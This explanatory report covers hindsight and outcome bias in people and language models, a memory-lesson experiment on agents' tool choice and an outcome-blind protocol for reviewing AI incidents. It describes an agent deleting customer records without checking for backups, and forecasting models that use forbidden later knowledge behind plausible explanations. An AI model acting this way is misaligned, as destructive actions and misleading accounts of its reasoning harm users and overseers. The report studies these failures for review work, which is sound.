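Each task has two tools that cost the same and a log of how often each has worked. In one example, the better tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's rate only to 83.8%. Nakayashiki chose the figures so that no single result could change which tool was better.

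The experiment has three steps:

1. A model reads a scripted account of a previous run. The agent in it used either the better or the worse tool, and Nakayashiki assigned it a success or a temporary failure.
2. The model writes a lesson from that account. It follows instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing system for building agents' memories, which has one instruction for successes and another for failures.
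3. A fresh session of the same model reads the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then names the tool it would call first in the next run.

The memory item could be the lesson from step 2 or an irrelevant fact about the task. It could also be the lesson from the opposite result, or a bare order to use the worse tool. The models gave 90,084 valid answers in total. When the previous run had used the better tool, they chose the worse tool this often:

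| Result of the previous run | With the lesson written from that result | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Chance failure | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Success | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A failure might put a model off the better tool even without a lesson, so Nakayashiki subtracts the effect of the failure alone:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

This is the study's main estimate, +0.112, with a margin of error from 0.097 to 0.126. With the two tools in the example, an effect of this size would lower the next run's success rate by about 2.7 points on average.

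The lesson had this effect only when combined with the reported failure. When the same lesson followed a report that the better tool had succeeded, models chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The lesson may have had its effect because it gave advice or because it mentioned the failure a second time. Nakayashiki suggests testing this with a note that records the failure and gives no advice.

### Whether avoiding the tool was a mistake

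For half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points for those tasks and 18.1 for the others. Without that statement, a model could reasonably switch tools in case the better one was still broken. But models given the irrelevant note also had information about the failure, and they hardly ever switched.

A model knew only that the notes came from earlier runs, so it might also have thought that the lesson drew on experience missing from the log. In fact, the lesson contained no new observations. The 4.2 points are therefore the clearest evidence of error, because the log in that task ruled out a continuing fault. The two figures come from different tasks, so the statement about independence may not explain the whole gap between them.

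It is less clear that the models' mistake was outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense, because nobody asked them to rate the original decision. In one lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max recommended trying the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. That advice is sensible mid-run and doesn't imply that the first choice was wrong. In the next session, the model applied it at the start of a new run and chose the worse tool. In other lessons, the models may have faulted the decision itself, but Nakayashiki did not measure how common each kind of lesson was.

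In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 gave much better advice, calling a failure "expected variance" and recommending keeping the more reliable tool. Its failure lessons named the worse tool 67% of the time, more often than any other model's, but it never chose that tool. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in these lessons but still chose it after 10.5% of the failures. A developer therefore can't find the harmful lessons just by searching for the worse tool's name.

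Planting a bad order in the agent's memory would not have revealed the problem either. After reading an order to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never followed it, and Grok 4.7 chose that tool in only 4 of 1,024 answers. Both models were more easily misled by lessons they had written themselves.

### Lucky successes

Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% of the time with the irrelevant note. The estimate corresponding to +0.112 was +0.002, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to an exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

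The instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes there was something to fix. After a lucky success, a lesson in favour of the worse tool would contradict clear evidence in the log for the other one. The scripted accounts also differed in that the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

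The result doesn't show that models are unaffected by lucky successes. A model could rate a reckless decision too highly because it worked and still pick the more reliable tool next time. People rated a rescue plan higher when it happened to save the company, but this experiment didn't test whether models' ratings change in the same way.

### Changing the instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two other ways of asking for a lesson. One kept ReasoningBank's instructions but added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The other used a single instruction after both successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one this often:

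| Model | Lesson from original instructions | Lesson with added note | Lesson from single instruction | Irrelevant memory item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
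| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The differences between models are at least as striking as those between instructions. Three models never made the mistake, while Qwen 3.8 Max made it more than a third of the time. Each model wrote the lessons it later read, so the table can't show whether Qwen wrote worse lessons or followed them less carefully. Having Qwen read Claude's lessons and Claude read Qwen's would help distinguish these explanations.

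Both changes helped on average, but neither worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 hardly improved under either. The single instruction had the lower average, but it introduced both the common wording and the option to recommend no change, and it's unclear which had the larger effect.

Such instructions could also teach an agent to ignore real warnings. According to the note given to the models, a single result is not, by itself, evidence about a decision. That was appropriate here because the log included each tool's record and every failure was temporary. It would be poor advice in the earlier example of 1,000 agents, where a single failure was strong evidence of carelessness. Nakayashiki didn't test what happens when a tool has really broken and the agent should switch.

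### Results the model already knows

In these experiments, the model learned the result from the prompt. If an event is well known, the model may have learned the result in training. In that case, leaving the result out of the case file doesn't hide it from the model, and telling the model to ignore it may not work.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, distinguish between a model knowing a result and using it. They first ask the model a question without restrictions to check that it knows the answer. Then they tell it to answer as if it were an earlier date. One prompt tells the model to assume that it is 1 September 2022 and asks for the price of Meta's shares a year later. If the model knows the real price and its forecast is within 3% of it, the researchers count this as leakage, meaning that the model used information from after the supposed date.

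A forecast made without knowledge of the real price could also come that close by luck. If forecasting errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30%, about 8% of forecasts would fall within 3% of the real price. A few apparent leaks are therefore weak evidence, but a high rate would be hard to explain by luck.

In another task, the model must decline to give the exact dates of unexpected events, such as disasters, that happen a week, a month or a year after the supposed date. This is a slightly odd test because the question reveals that the event happened and prompts the model to give the date. The remaining two tasks are to give facts about a topic and to name notable research papers, using only what was available before a cutoff.

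The tested models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leakage persisted across the models and five kinds of prompt, including one that explicitly banned later information and one that asked the model to check its own answer. It was more common when the event came soon after the supposed date. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. However, newer models' training data also covers more recent events, so there is more information they have to exclude.

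### The same economy in 2005 and 2030

A different test doesn't require researchers to know what the model has memorised. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, ask a model to forecast American interest rates, inflation or growth a year ahead from three current figures. They use two prompts that give the same figures but say that today is either 15 May 2005 or 15 February 2030. Both prompts forbid the model to use any knowledge from after May 2002. If the model obeys, the date should not affect its forecast, because it has only the three figures and what economists knew by 2002.

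Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each real date and each fake one. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave significantly different forecasts for the real and fake dates. The models also failed a second version of the test that allowed them to use knowledge up to the real date. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models mostly described the start of a recession when the date was real, but raised more concerns about inflation when the date was changed to one in 2030.

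Sometimes the leak was visible in the model's explanation. Qwen3's explanation for a forecast as of August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. DeepSeek's explanations were often harder to fault because they based the recession forecast on the figures alone. They looked suspicious only because DeepSeek reached a different conclusion when the same figures were dated 2030. A reviewer who read only one of the two explanations would probably have accepted it.

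Failing the test doesn't prove that a model looked ahead. It may have treated everything known up to "today" as allowed, or reacted to the date for some unrelated reason, as when Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for such date effects by comparing forecasts across several future dates, and most of those differences were much smaller than the ones between real and fake dates. A model could also use later knowledge and still pass, if it used that knowledge equally in both forecasts.

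This kind of hindsight matters only for events in the model's training data. The bypass patient's death is unlikely to be there, but the L'Aquila earthquake almost certainly is, so a model given only the minutes of the experts' meeting may still have information about what happened six days later. Whether the data covers a recent incident, such as AISI's test of Mythos 5 in July 2026, depends on when developers trained the model. An older model may be able to review the decision to leave the internet connected without information about how the test ended, but a newer and more capable one may already have been trained on the incident report.

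## Methods for reducing both biases

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. A judge's warning barely changed the verdicts in the Duluth flood case, and Fischhoff's students overestimated how likely the endings they had read were, even when he asked them to ignore those endings. A similar warning worked somewhat better on some, but not all, language models writing lessons for themselves.

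Other remedies change what people know or do instead of asking them to be careful. People can record a judgment before anyone knows the result, think about other possible results, be given the odds, or not be told the result.

### Acting before the result

Writing a forecast down preserves it, whereas people's memories of their forecasts can change. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people followed a series of events and repeatedly estimated the likelihood of a particular ending. After learning the ending, they tried to recreate their estimates. They remembered the rises and falls well but placed them too early, so they thought they had become confident sooner than they had. An engineer who watched an AI agent go wrong might likewise remember worrying at 2:00 when she first worried at 2:20, and a timestamped note would let her correct the mistake.

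Making a forecast first may reduce bias less when people judge someone else's decision. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tested this with a story about Ms. Russel, who doesn't protect her workers' lodgings against flooding. They asked 175 people to estimate the chance of a flood before reading the ending, then to estimate it again and judge her. The ending still affected the second estimate (d = 0.57), almost as much as it affected the estimates of people who hadn't made an earlier one (d = 0.66). Its effect on blame was d = 0.56 with an earlier estimate and d = 0.70 without one. None of the reductions was statistically significant.

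Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all their tests with a second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection and either hits another car or doesn't. When they pooled the results from the two stories, estimating the odds before learning the outcome reduced the outcome's effect on punishment and on how good the person's reasons seemed. It made no clear difference to the outcome's effect on estimated odds, negligence or blame. Perhaps people regarded their first estimate as out of date once they knew what had happened.

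Reviewing decisions promptly might also help. Roese and Vohs cite several studies in which hindsight bias grew with time, and suggest that people may judge best within a few hours, once emotions have settled but before details fade. The exact window is a guess, and in at least one experiment bias was lower after a week than immediately.

Experience reduces hindsight bias in some jobs. In another study that Roese and Vohs describe, baseball players used a batting simulator, predicted where each ball would land, saw where it went and then tried to recall their prediction. Expert players showed less hindsight bias than novices. But batters learn the result of every swing immediately, while judges and hospital reviewers seldom find out whether their verdicts were right. Roese and Vohs think that whether expertise helps depends on this kind of feedback, which could explain why one large review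 found a benefit from expertise and a later one found none.

### Thinking of other results

*Consider-the-opposite* means asking a judge to explain why a different result could have occurred. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tried it in 1977 on people reading about scientific studies. People who learned a study's result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to recur if the study were repeated, than people who considered it only as a possibility. Asking people to explain how the study could have come out the opposite way reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

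In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments with 608 people and found hindsight bias with an effect size of d = 0.40. FORRT's entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists this as a successful replication but mentions no test of the remedy.

Some support for the remedy comes from research on other biases. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, studied how people weigh new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both cases, getting people to consider the opposite corrected their judgments more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. Warnings about hindsight may fail because most people already think they are being fair, so a warning doesn't show them what to do differently.

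The test closest to a hospital review is a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, which Roese and Vohs describe. Clinicians read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and learned which was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but they still showed some.

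The alternative can be any plausible outcome, not just the exact opposite. In experiments by Markman and a co-author, people explained either one or two possible outcomes of an event and then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining any plausible second outcome made their judgments less biased. For the bypass patient, a reviewer could explain how he might have survived with complications, as well as how he might have recovered fully.

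Roese and Vohs think the remedy reminds people of facts they stopped considering once they knew the result, and keeps them from settling on the first cause they find. They call it consistently effective, which is hard to reconcile with the review by Guilbault and colleagues. That review found no average benefit from attempts to reduce hindsight bias, although the average covered several kinds of attempt.

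### Too many alternatives

If two reasons help, ten might seem better. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), found the reverse. They gave students Fischhoff's story about the Gurkha war and said that one side had won. Some students then had to list two or ten ways in which the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, these were the average estimates:

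| What the students did | Probability they gave to the winner's victory |
|---|---|
| Read no ending | 48.3% |
| Read the ending, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Read the ending, listed two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Read the ending, tried to list ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Knowing the ending raised the estimate by 9.9 points when students listed nothing and by 19.7 points when they tried to list ten alternatives. In the first experiment, with 56 students, bias was also much greater among those asked for ten alternatives than among those asked for two.

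Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median difficulty rating was 6 for thinking of ten alternatives and 3 for thinking of two. Students who struggled to think of ways the Gurkhas could have won apparently concluded that there weren't many. An earlier study by Schwarz and others supports this idea. People who recalled 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, but the pattern reversed when participants could blame the difficulty on background music.

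The Gurkha experiments did not include music, so they leave another explanation open. A student's later ideas are probably worse than her earlier ones, and after writing down several far-fetched routes to victory, she could reasonably doubt that victory was likely.

The evidence that asking for ten alternatives does harm is also much stronger than the evidence that asking for two helps. Two alternatives lowered the estimate by only 3.9 points compared with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 20. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three.

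Reviewers can avoid the difficulty if someone else supplies the alternative. In their next test, with 321 participants, Kneer and Skoczeń showed some people both possible endings of the flood story before telling them which one had happened, while others read only one ending. Seeing both endings cut the ending's effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 and its effect on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. The ending no longer significantly affected the estimated chance of a flood or judgments of negligence. The reduction in the effect on blame was not significant in this experiment alone (p = 0.066), but it was when Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories (p = 0.009).

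### Changing how the case looks

A reviewer can also compare the case with a similar one that caused no harm. When people saw two versions of the flood story side by side, most rated the lucky and unlucky farmers alike on everything except punishment. In the speeding story, 90% of people rated the two drivers as equally negligent and 86% blamed them equally, but only 48% gave them the same punishment. Hospitals rarely have two patients so alike, but companies that run the same AI model thousands of times can often find a near match.

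Seeing the problem as the actor saw it may also help. Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* describes a study in which some people tried to make sense of blurry photos and others judged their performance. The judges were less biased when they looked at the same parts of the photos as the first group. Watching the first group's gaze wander seemed to help the judges appreciate how hard the task was. For an AI agent's decision, the nearest equivalent is probably reading its log in order, including the dead ends, instead of a summary that skips to the important step.

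Vivid reconstructions of events can increase hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that showing a road accident as a computer animation more than doubled the bias, compared with text and diagrams. An animation has to show one course of events even where the evidence is uncertain. Roese and Vohs recommend viewing events from several angles and checking how much the reconstruction changes when some of the data is missing.

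### Advice from a language model

People could also ask a language model for a second opinion. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of this by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport. According to an accurate app, 11% of drivers arrive late by an industrial route and 15% by an express route. In the scenario, they had taken the industrial route, and their passenger had either caught the flight or missed it. Participants were asked which route they would take next time.

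Among people who answered without a language model, the share choosing the worse express route was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a successful trip. The gap was only 10 points among people who had to consult a model before answering. Making consultation optional helped significantly less, as did instructing the model to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. Direct advice therefore seems to have mattered more than encouragement to reflect.

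Many people gave up when they had to use the model. Only 70% of that group finished, compared with 94% of those without a model, so the people most prone to the bias may simply have left. But that could hardly explain the whole result. Suppose the model had no effect, and everyone who finished with it would also have finished without it. Those 70% showed a gap of 10 points. The other 24% would have needed a gap of 96 points to produce the 32 found without the model:

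(70 × 10 + 24 × 96) / 94 = 32.

Nearly all of them would have had to choose their route by the last result.

The trial measured what people would do next, not how they judged the past decision. A driver could follow the model's advice to take the industrial route again and still feel that taking it last time was a mistake. In another of BIT's scenarios, poor advice from the model made people more likely to be swayed by a pointless third option that makes an expensive magazine subscription look like a bargain. Some language models also avoid a sound choice after it fails once by chance, so a model's review of a decision may show the same bias.

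### Fixing the odds

Alice mistakenly guessed the risk of surgery after hearing that the patient had died. The direct remedy is to tell her the risk. In their last test, Kneer and Skoczeń told 169 people that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The outcome then had almost no effect on people's estimates of the chance of a flood (d = 0.10), and its effect on their judgments of negligence was no longer significant (d = 0.28).

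Blame and punishment still depended on the ending, though less than before. These are the effects (d) for each remedy in both stories:

| Judgment | No remedy | Estimated the odds first | Read both endings | Expert gave the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood: blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Flood: punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Speeding: blame | 0.52 | 0.68 | Not significant | 0.40 |
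| Speeding: punishment | 1.45 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.12 |

Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's figure worked best. That seems right for the estimated odds, which hindsight bias distorts, but reading both endings reduced the effect on punishment more in both stories. Small differences in the table may mean little, since two groups without a remedy showed effects of 0.70 and 0.94 on blame in the flood story.

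Over half of the participants also put the chance of a flood above the expert's 5% estimate, which they had just read. Some may have disbelieved the expert, and others may have had trouble setting the answer slider exactly. Kneer and Skoczeń think displaying the estimate more prominently would work better.

The remedy depends on the expert's estimate being free of hindsight bias. In the experiment, the expert said 5% whether or not the river flooded, because Kneer and Skoczeń wrote the testimony that way. A real expert usually makes the estimate after the flood. In the Duluth case, the city should have hired a bridge operator if the yearly risk was above 10%, and the risk estimated from the records was about 8%. If knowing about the flood leads an expert to say 13%, every juror who trusts the expert will find the city negligent, and with more confidence than if they had made their own guess.

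Kneer and Skoczeń recognise that experts could have too much influence, and suggest that testimony on risk should match the scientific consensus. That doesn't help if the consensus formed after the disaster. Safer options would be a forecast dated before the disaster, a calculation by a fixed method from earlier records, or an estimate from an expert who doesn't know what happened.

Even a perfect figure corrects only Alice's mistake and not Bob's, since he already accepts the odds.

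### Withholding the result

*Outcome-blind review* means judging a decision from the record available when it was made, with the result withheld. It deals with both biases, because a reviewer can't be swayed by a result she doesn't know.

When a physician has missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks clean to the unaided eye, a court could ask an expert who has seen the later X-ray whether the tumour was visible on the first one. It could instead mix the first X-ray with ordinary ones and have 20 radiologists who don't know about the tumour read them all. If three of the 20 flag it, and they also flag 15% of X-rays from healthy patients, three is the number expected for an X-ray that showed nothing. If 18 flag it, the physician probably missed something that most colleagues would have seen. "Blinded expert" can also mean an expert who doesn't know which side is paying, which guards against loyalty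 to a client but not against hindsight.

The Duluth and bankruptcy experiments give indirect evidence that blinding changes verdicts. In both, people who didn't know the result judged the decision less harshly than people who did. This doesn't show that every change is an improvement, because the result may have been fair evidence.

In the second bankruptcy study, imagining the failure in detail may have made people judge as harshly as knowing it had happened. So a blind reviewer probably shouldn't read a detailed description of the disaster and try to treat it as hypothetical.

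Courts can withhold part of the result by splitting a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear how badly the victim was hurt. Jurors still know from the lawsuit itself that something went wrong, so splitting a trial can help only if the severity of the harm affects their verdict. The evidence on that is mixed. In the railway study, the amount of damage made little difference to citizens' answers, but anaesthesiologists in another study were much less likely to call the same care appropriate when an injury was permanent instead of temporary. Neither study directly tested splitting a trial.

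### A protocol for an AI incident

AI incidents suit outcome-blind review because the record is often detailed and similar harmless cases are easy to find. Take the AI agent that deleted an old folder without checking for a backup and lost ten years of customer records. The company could review the decision in five steps, which combine remedies that researchers have mostly tested separately:

1. A coordinator who won't judge the case copies the agent's log up to and including the command to delete. She knows the ending, so she should choose the starting point by a fixed rule, such as the beginning of the task. Otherwise she may start where the warning signs look clearest.
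2. She removes clues to the ending, such as the word "incident" in a file name, comments that engineers added later, or an urgent deadline for this case alone. She keeps everything that the agent had access to, however bad it looks.
3. She adds the logs of nine deletions that caused no loss. They should match the first case in the kind of task, the agent's permissions and the age of the files. She shouldn't match them on whether the agent checked for a backup, because that is part of what the reviewers have to judge.
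4. Each reviewer works alone and records a verdict on all ten cases: whether the deletion was acceptable, how likely a permanent loss was, and two ways in which events could have gone. The coordinator then locks the answers.
5. She reveals what happened. The reviewers may revise their verdicts, but they have to record each change and the reason for it beside the original.

Suppose the agent skipped the check in six of the ten cases, and the reviewers call all six deletions unacceptable, although five did no harm. The company would learn that the fault is common and that the lost records were only its worst result. Reviewers who saw only the harmful case could have reached the same verdict on that deletion, but they would have missed the other five.

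### What the protocol costs

The most obvious cost is labour, since reviewers read ten logs instead of one. Clues can also survive the editing. With one harmful case in ten, a reviewer should start with a 10% suspicion of each. Suppose an odd gap in the timestamps appears in 80% of harmful logs and 20% of harmless ones. When she notices it, her suspicion should rise to

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 31%.

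The coordinator can check for leaks by asking reviewers, after they have given their verdicts, to guess which case ended badly. If 20 reviewers guess at random among ten cases, about two will be right. If nine are right, they were not guessing at random. They may have seen a leaked clue, or the decision in that case may have been visibly more dangerous than the others, so the coordinator also needs to ask for their reasons.

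Some reviewers will assume that harm occurred whatever is in the log, because companies seldom review a deletion that went well. Including harmless cases is the main protection against this. A reviewer who suspects all ten cases equally may judge them too harshly, but the comparison between them will still be fair. Famous incidents are harder to handle, because nobody can withhold the result from a human reviewer who has read about it or a language model that learned it in training.

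The log may also leave out the cause. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) points out that the causes of an AI system's behaviour are hard to work out from what people can observe. Faults can enter at many stages, including data updates and retraining. Suppose a recent update made the agent misread the label that marks important folders, and it deleted one. Its log might look sensible up to the deletion, and the loss might be the first sign of a fault, so reviewers who never learned of the loss would have no reason to look for one.

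### Keeping the evidence in the result

Hedden objects that removing hindsight bias can discard good evidence of this kind. That would be a strong objection to a review that ended at the fourth step. A two-stage review avoids this problem because the reviewers use the result after they have judged the record.

In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, a reviewer who has seen a clean log should record about a 1% chance that the agent was careless, then raise it to about 10% when she learns that the agent failed. If she wrote 60% instead, anyone checking the record could see that she had raised her estimate about 50 points more than the evidence justified.

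A 10% chance is too low to call the agent careless, but it may well justify inspecting the model or replaying the decision. The result can therefore be a reason to look for a hidden fault, but it isn't enough on its own to judge the agent.

In practice, reviewers will seldom have such exact figures. They can still separate good reasons for a change from bad ones:

| Reason for changing the verdict | What should change |
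|---|---|
| The investigation found a warning that the agent had received but the log had left out | The verdict on the decision |
| Backups fail more often than the reviewer thought | Future rules, and the verdict only if the agent could have known |
| The company lost ten years of records | What the company owes its customers, but not the verdict |

Bias can still enter at the second stage. The people who wrote down an estimate of the chance of a flood before learning the ending still showed most of the outcome effect. They didn't have to explain any change in their judgment, and they hadn't judged Ms. Russel's negligence in advance, so a two-stage review might do better. But it would be safer to let the first verdict stand unless a reviewer can name a new fact about the decision.

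The order also prevents a reviewer from counting the result twice, as Alice might have done with an ambiguous note. If the agent wrote "backup status unclear, proceeding" in its log, a reviewer who has to interpret those words before learning of the loss can't use the loss to interpret them.
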